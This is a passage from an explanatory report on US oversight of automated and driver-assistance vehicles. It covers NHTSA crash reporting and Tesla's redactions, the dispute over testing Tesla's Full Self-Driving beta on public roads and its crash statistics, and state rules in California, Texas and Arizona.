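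The agency estimates that the changes cut the companies' paperwork from 31,319 to 19,208 hours a year. It expects about 3,704 initial reports a year on Level 2 systems and 5,425 on ADS vehicles. The ADS figure is higher partly because the reporting thresholds are lower, and almost half of the ADS reports would concern crashes too minor for the five-day deadline.

In May 2026, after considering 14 public comments, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged. One commenter asked the agency to drop Level 2 systems from the order, but it refused, saying that reports on these systems had informed numerous investigations, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The current order runs for only three years from April 2025, but NHTSA plans to turn it into a regulation, which would give the reporting duty a more lasting basis.

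### How Ford learned of its own crashes

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks after it happened, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. The company learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month after it happened, when NTSB investigators asked for details. Extending the reporting deadline from one day to five makes little difference compared with these delays.

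Both cars could send data to Ford, but Ford had not designed its data programmes to identify reportable crashes. In particular, the cars did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. Their 911 Assist feature calls the emergency services through the driver's phone. It made no call in San Antonio, probably because the driver had not switched it on. It did call in Philadelphia, but the crash data Ford received did not include whether BlueCruise was active.

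Ford filed 35 Level 2 reports between July 2021 and December 2025. The NTSB examined how the company had learned of each crash.

| Source | July 2021 to May 2024 | June 2024 to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver or driver's representative | 7 | 9 |
| Owner's complaint to NHTSA | 1 | 1 |
| Data sent by the car | 1 | 1 |
| NTSB inquiry | 1 | 0 |
| Ford's search of social media | 1 | 0 |
| Another automation developer | 0 | 1 |
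| Ford's own testing | 0 | 1 |
| Unknown | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 17 | 18 |

Neither of the two reports credited to data from the car clearly shows that a customer's car alerted Ford to a reportable crash. One concerned a pickup truck that Ford was using to test a system still in development. In the other, according to the written description, the driver told Ford about the crash. The 11 reports with unknown sources could include such a case.

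### Does the database miss crashes?

Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 crashes from July 2021 to December 2025, about 85 per cent of those reported by all manufacturers. The next two companies reported 99 and 60, and nine manufacturers reported fewer than ten each. Tesla learned of 83 per cent of those it reported from data its cars sent.

The Board concluded that the Level 2 database probably omits some relevant crashes. It noted that 54 per cent of 2023 models from nine large manufacturers other than Tesla had lane centring, and 68 per cent had adaptive cruise control. It thought these companies' crash totals were suspiciously low given how many cars with these features were on the road.

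That comparison is weaker than it looks because it counts cars that have the equipment, not how often drivers use it. Tesla's drivers may simply cover far more miles with automation on. The Philadelphia crash is better evidence because it entered the database only after a federal investigator contacted Ford, and most crashes would never prompt such a call.

NHTSA warns on its web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that manufacturers may not hear of a crash in a privately owned car unless the owner contacts them. Even then, the owner may not mention that the automation was on.

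Tesla's crash data are also incomplete. When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in 2024, it found that Tesla mostly received data about crashes in which an airbag or similar device had deployed. Only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police involve an airbag deployment. Senator Markey's office told NHTSA in a letter that a severe crash can also destroy the equipment that sends the data, and that this had reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. Tesla also filed many reports months after the crashes, and in August 2025 NHTSA began examining why. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

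Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, wants NHTSA to change the definition of "notice" so that any company that can receive data from its cars or monitor how they perform has a duty to find and report their crashes. NHTSA kept its definition and pointed out that notice already covers information from any source. But a company can still comply fully without looking for crashes. The NTSB's proposed remedy, recommendation H-26-2, would make new Level 2 cars notify their manufacturers automatically.

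### Why more reports do not mean a worse system

In an invented example, two companies sell Level 2 systems. Company A has more customers and receives data from nearly all its cars, while Company B relies mostly on calls from drivers.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | 1,000 million | 200 million |
| Reportable crashes that happened | 100 | 40 |
| Share the company learns about | 90 per cent | 25 per cent |
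| Reports to NHTSA | 90 | 10 |
| Reports per 100 million miles | 9 | 5 |
| Actual crashes per 100 million miles | 10 | 20 |

Company B's cars crash twice as often per mile as Company A's, but A reports nine times as many crashes. Dividing by miles narrows the gap, but A still has the higher reported rate because B never learns of most of its crashes. A fair comparison would need both the mileage and a similar chance of detecting each crash. It would also have to account for the roads, since a system used mainly on freeways should have fewer crashes per mile than one used in cities.

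The example also shows how crash reporting can discourage companies from collecting better data. If Company B improved its data collection, its crash reports could quadruple even though its cars were no more dangerous, and news coverage would probably not explain why.

NHTSA does not require companies to report mileage under the order. Some commenters asked for it in 2026, but the agency replied that the order was an early-warning tool, not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. NHTSA can ask for mileage when it opens an investigation. The agency's reply is reasonable for finding defects, because even a single crash can reveal one. But the lack of mileage data leaves the public without federal figures to check manufacturers' claims about crashes per mile against.

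### What companies may keep secret

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, with some details removed. To protect people's privacy, it leaves out the day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number. Companies may also ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information:

- the version of the automation system;
- whether the car was within its operational design domain;
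- the narrative, a written account of what happened.

NHTSA decided that the other items could not be confidential, partly because police reports and public databases already contain similar facts. To keep parts of the narrative confidential, a company must put brackets around the specific words and justify its request in a letter. NHTSA says requests should be "narrowly tailored". But once a company files a request properly, the agency withholds the information until its chief counsel decides, so a broad request can keep a whole narrative secret in the meantime.

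Tesla has withheld the narrative in 99.9 per cent of its Level 2 reports, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). In nearly all of these reports, it also withholds the software version and whether the car was within its operational design domain. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their narratives.

Tesla also withheld every narrative about its ADS vehicles, which no other operator of such vehicles did. In May 2026, it released all 17, and they were largely favourable to the company. Electrek, which had criticised the secrecy, concluded that the automation was not at fault in most of the crashes, though it found a few concerning.

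### What journalists recovered in 2026

Tesla's Level 2 reports still include the city, month, vehicle model, type of road and time of the crash. In 2026, Electrek began using these details to match the reports to fatal crashes that local news outlets had covered without mentioning automation.

For example, one Tesla report can be matched to a crash in Moraine, Ohio. The report described a fatal collision between a 2024 Model X and a motorcycle at 00:09 UTC (8:09 p.m. local time). Police had put the Moraine crash at about 8:15 p.m., and Electrek found no other fatal motorcycle crash there that month. The match is convincing, but it establishes only that the driver-assistance system was engaged, not whether the car detected the motorcycle.

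The same limit applies to a crash in Clute, Texas, that killed a 23-year-old man in his Model 3. The public account was that he had probably had a medical episode, while Tesla had told NHTSA that its automation was engaged. Both may be true, since a driver can fall ill while a car is steering itself, though Electrek argued that they could not both be the whole story. If he did fall ill, the narrative and the car's data could show what the system did next.

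In *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, Popa (2026) reports that two other fatal crashes involved Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, and that Tesla redacted the explanation. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the software stopped the cars, the drivers did, or something had already gone wrong.

Tesla reported 236 crashes for July 2026, a monthly record, and four of them were fatal (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). The record may partly reflect the growing number of people who use Tesla's software. In November, Hill and Parkinson reported three more fatal crashes in which Autopilot or FSD was engaged (2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*).

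### Should the narratives be public?

Companies argue that the withheld details could help their competitors. If every report named the software version and described the crash, a rival could work out which situations a system handles badly and whether each update improved it. Tesla made a similar argument in 2025 when it opposed a *Washington Post* lawsuit seeking NHTSA's data. Federal law also limits what NHTSA can publish by protecting trade secrets, and companies may supply less detail if they expect it to become public.

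Publishing full crash narratives could also compromise privacy. Electrek's work shows that a few ordinary facts can be enough to identify a crash, and therefore the people in it. A narrative could add details about a driver's health or behaviour that the family never wanted published.

Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details deserve protection, but says that an account of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. Other road users bear part of the risk, and researchers need the narratives to find patterns that NHTSA might miss. Confidentiality also affects state governments, because NHTSA says it cannot give them the protected information. A state deciding whether to let a company operate on its roads may therefore see no more than the public does.

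The companies' case for withholding information is strongest for the software version, since publishing it would let rivals track a system's progress. Their case for withholding whole narratives is much weaker. A statement that a car stopped in a traffic lane and another vehicle hit it reveals little about how the software works, and most large manufacturers already publish such accounts. Privacy justifies removing only identifying or medical details.

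NHTSA could release more crash information without a new law. It already tells companies in its order to mark only the words that need protection, and its chief counsel can reject a confidentiality claim that covers an entire crash narrative. The agency said in May 2026 that it would keep reviewing what companies had marked as confidential. It could start with the fatal crashes, which are few enough for its lawyers to examine individually.

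## Why is the release of beta driving software on public roads disputed?

Tesla gives customers driving software that it is still developing, collects data as they use it on public roads, and corrects faults with further updates. Critics call this testing on people who never agreed to it. Tesla and its supporters reply that a driver supervises every trip and that no private test could find as many faults. The dispute began when Tesla released Full Self-Driving Beta in October 2020 and has continued since Tesla dropped "beta" from the name in 2024.

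### From a small pilot to driverless taxis

Tesla first released its "Full Self-Driving" beta to customers it selected from its early access programme. Hackaday (2020), a technology site, pointed out that the software was still Level 2 despite its name. Tesla warned testers that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" (Smith, *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, 2021). By September 2021 there were about 2,000 testers, and Tesla was preparing to let other owners apply through a button in the car, though it said it would admit only good drivers.

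Tesla released version 10.3 to testers on the weekend of 23 October 2021, and some of their cars gave false collision warnings or braked for no reason. After about a day, Tesla put the cars back on the previous version, then sent out a corrected one. Smith quotes Musk's explanation that it is "impossible to test all hardware configs in all conditions with internal QA", meaning the company's own quality checks. Supporters could point to how quickly Tesla corrected the problem, while critics could object that cars had braked unexpectedly in ordinary traffic.

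Tesla opened the beta in November 2022 to any owner in North America who had paid for it. The table shows how use grew, with figures for 2022 and 2023 that count the vehicles in Tesla's recalls and later figures that count active subscriptions worldwide.

| Date | Scale |
|---|---|
| September 2021 | About 2,000 testers |
| Early 2022 | 53,822 vehicles |
| February 2023 | 362,758 vehicles |
| June 2025 | 950,000 subscriptions |
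| June 2026 | 1.48 million subscriptions |
| September 2026 | 1.74 million subscriptions |

Tesla still called the software a beta in December 2023, when version 12.1 went first to more than 15,000 cars owned by its employees, according to Teslarati (2023). In 2024 it renamed the software Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but the driver's duties stayed the same. In October 2026, Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading, but kept the old name in the United States, according to Lambert's *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026).

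Tesla also began removing human supervisors from its own taxis. Its Robotaxi service started in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car. Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) dates the first unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston to April 2026. By August, the Austin fleet also appeared to be running without supervisors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). The Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, joined the Austin fleet in September.

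In October, the driverless service covered only six metropolitan areas, mostly in limited zones and largely away from highways, and its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had a human supervisor. Tesla expected to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars between April and June 2027, but only to owners who add their cars to the Robotaxi fleet, according to Lambert's *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (2026). Outside the Robotaxi zones, owners would still have to supervise. Tesla also aimed to sell Cybercabs to the public by the end of 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe* (2026).

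### What the NTSB objected to

The NTSB objected to the beta on 1 February 2021, less than four months after its release, in response to NHTSA's request for comments on a possible safety framework for vehicles with an ADS. The NTSB wrote that by releasing the beta, Tesla was "testing on public roads a highly automated AV technology" with limited oversight or reporting requirements. It noted Tesla's disclaimer that drivers must supervise, but said NHTSA's "hands-off approach" still posed a potential risk to motorists and other road users.

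The letter mainly criticized NHTSA, which believed that companies carried out a rigorous safety analysis before testing prototypes on public roads. The NTSB called this "probably unrealistic" and cited Uber's fatal test in Tempe and the Las Vegas shuttle, whose operator had wrongly assured NHTSA that a trained attendant would always be able to take control.

Those cases gave the NTSB good reason to distrust safety plans that nobody had checked. They were weaker evidence about Tesla's beta, since the Board had not yet investigated a crash involving it. NHTSA partly addressed the objection later in 2021 with its Standing General Order, which required companies to report serious Level 2 crashes but did not add any check before release.

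Homendy wrote to Musk on 25 October 2021, two days after version 10.3 went out. She said that releasing Full Self-Driving to customers undercut Tesla's claim that safety was its primary design requirement. According to Krisher (2021), in *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*, Tesla was testing the software "without first addressing the very design shortcomings" that had allowed three fatal crashes. Homendy asked for the two safeguards the Board had wanted since 2017: limits on where the system works and better checks on the driver.

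Tesla could have met her objection without ending customer testing, by limiting the beta to fewer roads and monitoring drivers more strictly. Its cars have since begun checking the driver with a cabin camera as well as by force on the steering wheel, but the software still works on nearly every kind of road.

### The case for release

Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety dossier supporting its application for European approval, is the company's fullest defence. The driver remains responsible throughout, and the car warns an inattentive driver and eventually stops. Tesla therefore argues that regulators should judge the driver and the software together. On this view, the software can make mistakes and still be safe to release if drivers catch enough of them.

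The dossier also helps explain why Tesla wants customers to do so much of the driving. In North America, cars with its newer computer had 382 major collisions in 1.91 billion miles with the software on from January to October 2025, or about one every five million miles. Tesla counts a collision as major if it sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. Customers covered about 2,400 times the distance that Tesla's own engineers drove with the software in eight European countries, which was 793,000 miles. At the North American rate, a fleet driving 793,000 miles would have less than a one-in-five chance of even one major collision.

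Supporters add that Tesla can correct faults quickly. Between 2024 and 2025, the rate of major collisions with the software on fell by 43 per cent on busier town streets, while the rate for manually driven Teslas there hardly changed. A major new version that Tesla released at the end of 2024 may explain the improvement, but many new people had also started using the software.

The last argument for early release is that delay leads to more deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation modelled this for driverless cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). In most of their scenarios, introducing the cars when they were only 10 per cent safer than the average human driver saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. Early introduction prevented some deaths at once, and use on the road helped the cars improve sooner.

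This is a serious argument, but it assumes that the cars are safer than human drivers when they go on sale. If they are not, early release causes more deaths. The point about rare events is also limited, because a car can record them while a person is driving. The software has to be in control only when Tesla wants to learn what happens after the software's own decisions.

### Is it testing?

Both sides agree that drivers had to supervise the beta, but they disagree about whether this requirement made it a driver-assistance system or an automated driving system (ADS) under test. The classification matters legally because states that require testing permits generally require them only for an ADS.

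In *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (JURIST, 2021), William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman argued that Tesla's Full Self-Driving beta was a self-driving system under test. They cited SAE's standard, which bases a feature's level on its "production design intent" and says that a Level 4 design does not become Level 2 merely because a test driver has to supervise it. They also compared the definition of Level 4 with the way Tesla described Full Self-Driving to buyers.

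| What Level 4 requires | Tesla's description |
|---|---|
| The system drives for a sustained period | It makes "short and long distance trips" |
| It works in defined conditions | It works in "almost all circumstances" |
| It needs no human help, even if something fails | It needs "no action" from the person in the driver's seat |
| Its maker intends it to do all this | It "is designed to be able to" do so |

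If Tesla meant the driver to take over after a failure, the system would be Level 3, which is still an automated driving system (ADS). Tesla also called its users beta testers and chose which owners could take part. In Tesla's letters to California's regulator, Widen and Koopman found no clear statement that the beta was Level 2. In one letter, Tesla described only what the software could do at the time. In another, it wrote that the "final release" would be Level 2.

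They thought that if Tesla intended to build a Level 4 system, it was testing one, and that if it did not, the name "Full Self-Driving" misled customers. A California judge ruled in December 2025 that Tesla had overstated what the software could do, according to InsideEVs.

Tesla relies on the same section of the SAE standard. In the dossier, Tesla says the feature's design intent is Level 2, however capable the software is, because the company designed it for a driver who watches for hazards at all times. Some public bodies have accepted this classification. Wisconsin DOT's *Connected and Automated Vehicles*, for instance, lists the beta as a Level 2 system and holds the driver responsible.

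Tesla is describing the version in the car today, while Widen and Koopman are describing the product that Tesla is trying to build. Smith, also a legal scholar, calls these the functional level and the aspirational level. He considered the beta driver assistance at the functional level and self-driving at the aspirational level. In 2016 he had criticised Uber for testing without a permit but hesitated to say the same of Tesla, because Tesla's customers were on the road mainly to get somewhere. He changed his view once Tesla put the beta in a few cars to develop it.

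"Testing" is the better description for 2020 and 2021, whatever SAE level applies, because Tesla picked the users, called them testers and withdrew a version when it went wrong. The word fits less well now that more than a million people subscribe to a product with "Supervised" in its name. But Tesla is also developing its driving software for unsupervised taxis, which makes it easier to show that the company aims for the software to drive without supervision.

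Tesla's design documents could show what the company intended each release to become and how it used customers' data, but they would not settle whether the law should regulate a car by what it does now or by what its maker hopes it will do later. Widen and Koopman (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation & Trust*, proposed that regulators stop relying on SAE levels and separate test vehicles from production vehicles. Their proposal would work well for a prototype with a paid crew but is harder to apply to a family's car that receives new driving software every few weeks.

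### Can ordinary drivers supervise it?

Tesla's case for releasing beta software depends on drivers noticing its mistakes in time. If the NTSB is right that people grow complacent about a reliable system, drivers could supervise the software less carefully as it improves.

Surveys suggest that many owners misunderstand their role. The NTSB's report on the Ford crashes cites a 2022 IIHS survey of about 600 people who regularly used one of three Level 2 systems. Twelve per cent of those using Nissan's system said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42 per cent for Tesla's Autopilot and just over half for General Motors' Super Cruise. These answers measure people's beliefs rather than their driving. Super Cruise had a camera that watched the driver, so its users may have felt comfortable partly because they expected a warning.

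A later IIHS study recorded the behaviour of 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot and received 3,858 reminders to pay attention. They learned to respond soon enough to stop the reminders from escalating, and some then went back to what they had been doing. The sample was small, and the cars judged attention by the steering wheel alone, but the study suggests that drivers can learn to satisfy a monitoring system without watching the road more closely.

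Tesla draws the opposite conclusion from much more recent data. Between October and December 2025, its software made 513 million lane changes in North America. Only 2.5 per cent of them came within seven seconds after an attention warning from the car. On highways, Tesla's cars detected signs of driver fatigue 0.44 times per 1,000 miles with the software on and 1.34 times per 1,000 miles in manual driving.

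These figures are less reassuring than they look. The 2.5 per cent amounts to 13 million lane changes in two months, each made soon after the car had warned the driver. It also excludes any lapse the car failed to detect. The NTSB found that Ford's camera could mistake a driver looking at a phone for one looking at the road. Nobody outside Tesla has published a comparable test of these results.

The fatigue comparison may have a similar flaw. Tesla says its drowsiness warning responds to "fatigued driving patterns". If those patterns include drifting within the lane, a tired driver would show fewer of them while the software steers.

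Tesla also studied where drivers looked before a lane change. With the software on, about 92 per cent checked a mirror, a side window or the screen in the five seconds beforehand. This was slightly more than in manual driving for lane changes to the left, and clearly more for those to the right. But the drivers were engineers working for Tesla in Europe. Their results suggest that trained people can supervise the software well, which critics of customer testing do not deny.

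A driver's own experience is a poor guide to how closely the software needs to be watched. At a rate of one major collision every five million miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year with the software on would average about 400 years between major collisions. Smaller mistakes are far more common, but a driver could easily have a year of smooth trips and conclude that the car no longer needs watching. Some owners now use the software for 95 per cent of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026).

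Better evidence could settle much of this dispute. Independent researchers could put cameras in owners' cars for several months to record where the owners look and how quickly they respond when the software makes a mistake. They could then compare the owners with trained test drivers. If owners did nearly as well, the case for customer testing would be much stronger. The evidence so far gives more reason to doubt that they would.

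### Do the crash rates support release?

Tesla claims, based on its own collision figures, that cars using its driving software have seven times fewer major collisions than the American average. In November 2025 it reported 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion miles with the software on in North America, or one for every 5.1 million miles. It put the American average at one for every 698,781 miles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025).

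Tesla's comparison with the U.S. average is misleading. The average car on American roads is more than 12 years old and lacks many of the safety features in a new Tesla, as Koopman pointed out in *New Tesla FSD safety data*. Tesla counts its own collisions when a restraint deploys, but bases the national figure on crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Its "U.S. average" for highways is also an estimate, because Tesla divided the national figure between highways and other roads using the proportions from its own manually driven cars.

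A fairer comparison is with people driving similar Teslas themselves. Manually driven Teslas with modern safety features had one major collision about every 2.2 million miles, according to February 2026 figures in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. This comparison reduces FSD's advantage in miles per major collision from about seven times to a little over two.

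Part of the remaining advantage exists because drivers use automation more on highways, where crashes are rarer. In the invented example below, the software is worse than a human driver on both highways and other roads.

| | Software on | Manual driving |
|---|---|---|
| Highway miles | 90 million | 40 million |
| Highway crashes | 27 | 8 |
| Highway crashes per million miles | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| City miles | 10 million | 60 million |
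| City crashes | 12 | 60 |
| City crashes per million miles | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| All crashes | 39 | 68 |
| All crashes per million miles | 0.39 | 0.68 |

The software crashes 50 per cent more often than a person on highways and 20 per cent more often in the city. Yet its overall crash rate is 43 per cent lower, because nine-tenths of its miles are on highways, which are safer. A company could therefore publish accurate overall figures that lead buyers to believe the software drives more safely than a person.

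Tesla's real figures do not reverse in this way. In the dossier, Tesla breaks down North American collisions from January to October 2025 by road type. The table shows major collisions per million miles, where "manual" means a person driving a Tesla with modern safety features.

| Type of road | Software on | Manual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45 per cent lower |
| Main through road | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69 per cent lower |
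| Busier street within a town | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50 per cent lower |
| Local street | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40 per cent lower |

Differences in road type exaggerate the software's apparent benefit. Highways made up 63 per cent of the miles driven with the software on but only 46 per cent of manual miles. On the raw totals, the software's collision rate was 61 per cent lower than the manual rate. If the software had driven the same mix of roads as the manual cars, with its collision rate on each type of road unchanged, its overall rate would have been 48 per cent lower. About four-fifths of the apparent benefit therefore remains.

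Other differences could account for the rest. The software figures cover only cars with Tesla's newer computer, while the manual figures also include older cars. Tesla could not adjust for weather, traffic, darkness or the difficulty of a junction, and it warns against treating the results as proof of cause and effect. Drivers may switch the software off when conditions get worse, so more of the hardest miles would be counted as manual driving.

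Koopman also criticised how Tesla counts collisions. Tesla attributes a crash to the software only if the system was on in the five seconds before it, whereas NHTSA's reporting order uses a 30-second window. If a driver takes over in a difficult situation and crashes ten seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. Tesla may also never receive data from the most severe crashes. Koopman concluded that the November figures were not useful evidence about safety in either direction.

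That verdict was fair for the November comparison with the national average. The dossier deserves somewhat more weight, because it separates types of road and Tesla had its data audited together with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. For other factors to explain the whole 48 per cent gap, the manual miles would have to be about twice as dangerous as the software's miles for reasons unrelated to the software. This is possible, since Koopman cites death rates that differ by a factor of five or more between kinds of highway. But the figures make it harder to believe that supervised use has been far more dangerous than ordinary driving.

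Collision figures for supervised driving are weak evidence of how safe the software is on its own, because drivers prevented an unknown number of collisions. The driverless taxis could provide better evidence, but they had covered only about two million miles by the autumn of 2026. Manually driven Teslas would have about 1.5 major collisions in that distance away from highways. Even if the taxis had no major collisions, their true rate could still be about twice that of manually driven Teslas, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

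Tesla could produce much stronger evidence about supervised use by randomly choosing which owners get a free trial of the software. It already gives owners free 30-day trials, Teslarati reported in December 2024. If Tesla counted every crash among owners who got the trial and owners who didn't, whether or not the software was on, differences in roads, weather and drivers would largely even out. The comparison would need a very large number of owners because major collisions are rare, but Tesla has millions.

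### Did other road users agree to the risk?

*The Ethics of Autonomous Car Testing* (Ionescu, 2021) quoted a description of Tesla owners as "guinea pigs" for the company. The owners had at least asked for the software and read a warning, while the drivers around them had done neither. A failure can also kill people outside the car, as it did Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. In the two Ford crashes, all three people who died were outside the Ford.

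However, the Ford cases show that the lack of consent is not limited to beta software, because BlueCruise was a finished product. Nobody asks pedestrians to approve each new driver or car, and if every road user had a veto, nobody could drive. Supporters of release can reasonably ask why Tesla's software should need consent when a learner driver does not.

One objection to the beta's release is that no public body set terms for it comparable to those legislators have set for learner drivers. A learner needs a permit and a supervisor, and must pass a test before driving alone. The public has accepted the risk learners pose through its representatives, even though individuals have not. Tesla decided who could use the beta, on which roads, and when it was ready for more people.

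Beta software also poses different risks from a learner driver. A learner's mistake affects one car, but a faulty update can cause the same mistake in every car that receives it. Instructors stay alert because they expect learners to make mistakes, while someone supervising good software may stop expecting them. A company can also pay trained staff to test its software, though given the mileage figures, they could not encounter nearly as many rare events as customers do.

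New car models are a closer comparison, because some also turn out to have dangerous defects after they go on sale. But federal standards for those cars cover brakes, lights and crash protection, not how software drives. Tesla's supporters could reply that Congress chose self-certification, so the public has agreed to let manufacturers sell what the law does not forbid. This is legally true but weaker as a moral argument, because Congress chose self-certification in 1966, when no car on sale could steer itself through a town.

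Evidence can settle part of this dispute. If the software clearly reduced injuries to people outside the car, most of them would have little reason to object. Tesla's main figures are poorly suited to showing whether it does, because a car can kill a pedestrian without setting off an airbag. Tesla says that federal death records include some incidents that are difficult to detect or in which no restraint deployed. It could publish separate figures for collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, with the miles driven on each type of road.

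The rest of the dispute is about values, and more crash data cannot settle it. Suppose the software prevented ten deaths and caused two that a human driver would have avoided. Eight fewer people would die, but the two victims would have had no say in the decision. Someone who cares only about the total number of deaths would release the software. Someone who thinks a company needs permission before it exposes strangers to a new danger might refuse, or might accept the same risk if a legislature had approved it.

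## What do states, courts and Congress add to federal oversight?

States and courts have powers over automated driving that federal agencies lack. A state can take driverless cars off its roads by suspending a permit, and a jury can order a manufacturer to pay people its product has harmed. Congress could set a single national framework, but by early December 2026 it had passed none of the main bills on the subject.

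### What federal law leaves to the states

Federal law preempts, or overrides, some state rules. Where a federal vehicle safety standard is in force, 49 U.S.C. § 30103 bars states from setting a different standard for the same aspect of performance. For example, Texas could not make cars stop in a shorter distance than the federal braking standard requires. A state may adopt an identical standard, and it may set a higher one for vehicles it buys for its own use.

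Section 30103 bars a different state rule only where a federal standard covers the same aspect of performance. NHTSA has no standard for how well software drives, so states have more room to regulate driving software than to regulate brakes. A future federal standard for driving software would displace any different state rule it covered, even a stricter one. A weak federal standard could therefore leave people in a state with demanding rules less protected than they are now.

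States also keep their powers to license drivers, decide who may operate on their roads and enforce traffic law. A state that withholds a permit until a company shows that its cars obey traffic law is controlling the use of its roads, but it is also evaluating the cars' driving software.

Section 30103 also preserves lawsuits under common law, the law that judges develop through their decisions, so a manufacturer that meets a federal standard can still be liable. In a 2000 case about airbags, the Supreme Court held that a claim cannot proceed if it conflicts with the purpose of a federal standard. This defence is hard to use for Level 2 systems because no federal standard covers their overall performance.

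### California, Texas and Arizona

Most crashes that automated vehicle companies have reported to NHTSA since 2021 happened in California (1,352), Arizona (435) and Texas (237), according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). These totals mainly reflect where companies operate. The three states regulate driverless cars very differently.

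| | California | Texas | Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to run driverless cars | Separate permits for testing and deployment | One authorisation for commercial use | No state testing permit; the company files a statement and a plan for dealing with police |
| What the company must show | Test mileage and a safety case | Its own statement that the cars meet the legal requirements | Its own statement that the cars meet the legal requirements |
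| Reporting | Crashes, mileage, system failures and cars stuck in traffic | Ordinary duties after a crash | Ordinary duties after a crash |
| Power to intervene | Suspend or revoke a permit, or restrict the fleet | Suspend, revoke or restrict the authorisation if the cars endanger the public | Order a company to stop if it has not filed the documents |
| Level 2 | No permit, but limits on misleading marketing | No permit | No permit |

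In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for automated vehicles, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. Under rules adopted in April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment. It must cover 50,000 miles in each testing phase for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It must also prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle and the company's operations are safe.

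The mileage requirement for cars can reveal software that often makes mistakes, but it is a poor test of the risk of serious crashes. Software with ten times as many major collisions per mile as manually driven modern Teslas would still have about an 80 per cent chance of completing 50,000 miles without one. The state therefore has to rely mostly on the safety case to judge rare dangers.

California's new reporting rules fill some of the gaps in federal data. Companies must report total mileage, so the state can calculate crash rates, which the data from NHTSA's Standing General Order do not allow. They must also send crash reports in the federal format, even if NHTSA ends its own requirement. The DMV no longer asks for "disengagements", times when a test car's automation switched off because of a fault or a safety concern. Those counts were hard to compare because a cautious test driver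 would take over more often than a relaxed one.

Companies must instead report each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive it away. They must include how long the car was there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. The California Assembly Transportation Committee notes that the DMV previously learned of such events only from social media and the news. In December 2025, for instance, a power outage in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo cars stopped in the road.

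Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, according to the law firm Covington (2026). The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. The notice carries no fine, so its effect depends on what the DMV does with it. Emergency officials can also order driverless cars out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave.

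Texas had no state permit for driverless cars until 2026. A law passed in 2025, Senate Bill 2807, requires companies to get authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department before they carry passengers or goods without a human driver. In a process that resembles federal self-certification, a company must state that its cars can obey traffic law, record data and reach a safe stop if the system fails. It must also give the state a plan for emergency crews.

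Texas's authorisation requirement had not yet taken effect when Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses in Austin in late 2025 and January 2026, so the state had no permit to suspend. The city could not impose its own rules either, because state law bars local governments from regulating automated vehicles. The school district could therefore only ask Waymo to pause operations.

Arizona has the lightest rules of the three. Under a 2021 law, a company that wants to run cars without a human driver must file a plan for dealing with police and certify that the cars can obey traffic law and stop safely after a failure. A company that tests with a human driver does not need to file the plan. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB had recommended that Arizona require testing companies to apply for permission and explain how they would manage crashes and inattentive operators, but the 2021 law does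 not require this.

The governor of Arizona nevertheless suspended Uber's testing eight days after that crash, which shows that a state with few rules can act quickly when a crash attracts enough attention. A permit system is more useful for the less dramatic problems that precede a serious crash, because it gives officials regular information and a legal basis for acting on it.

None of the three states requires a permit for a Level 2 car, however capable its software. Tesla can therefore sell Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in all three, but it needs California's permits before it can remove the supervisors from its taxis there.

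### Cruise and the limits of suspension

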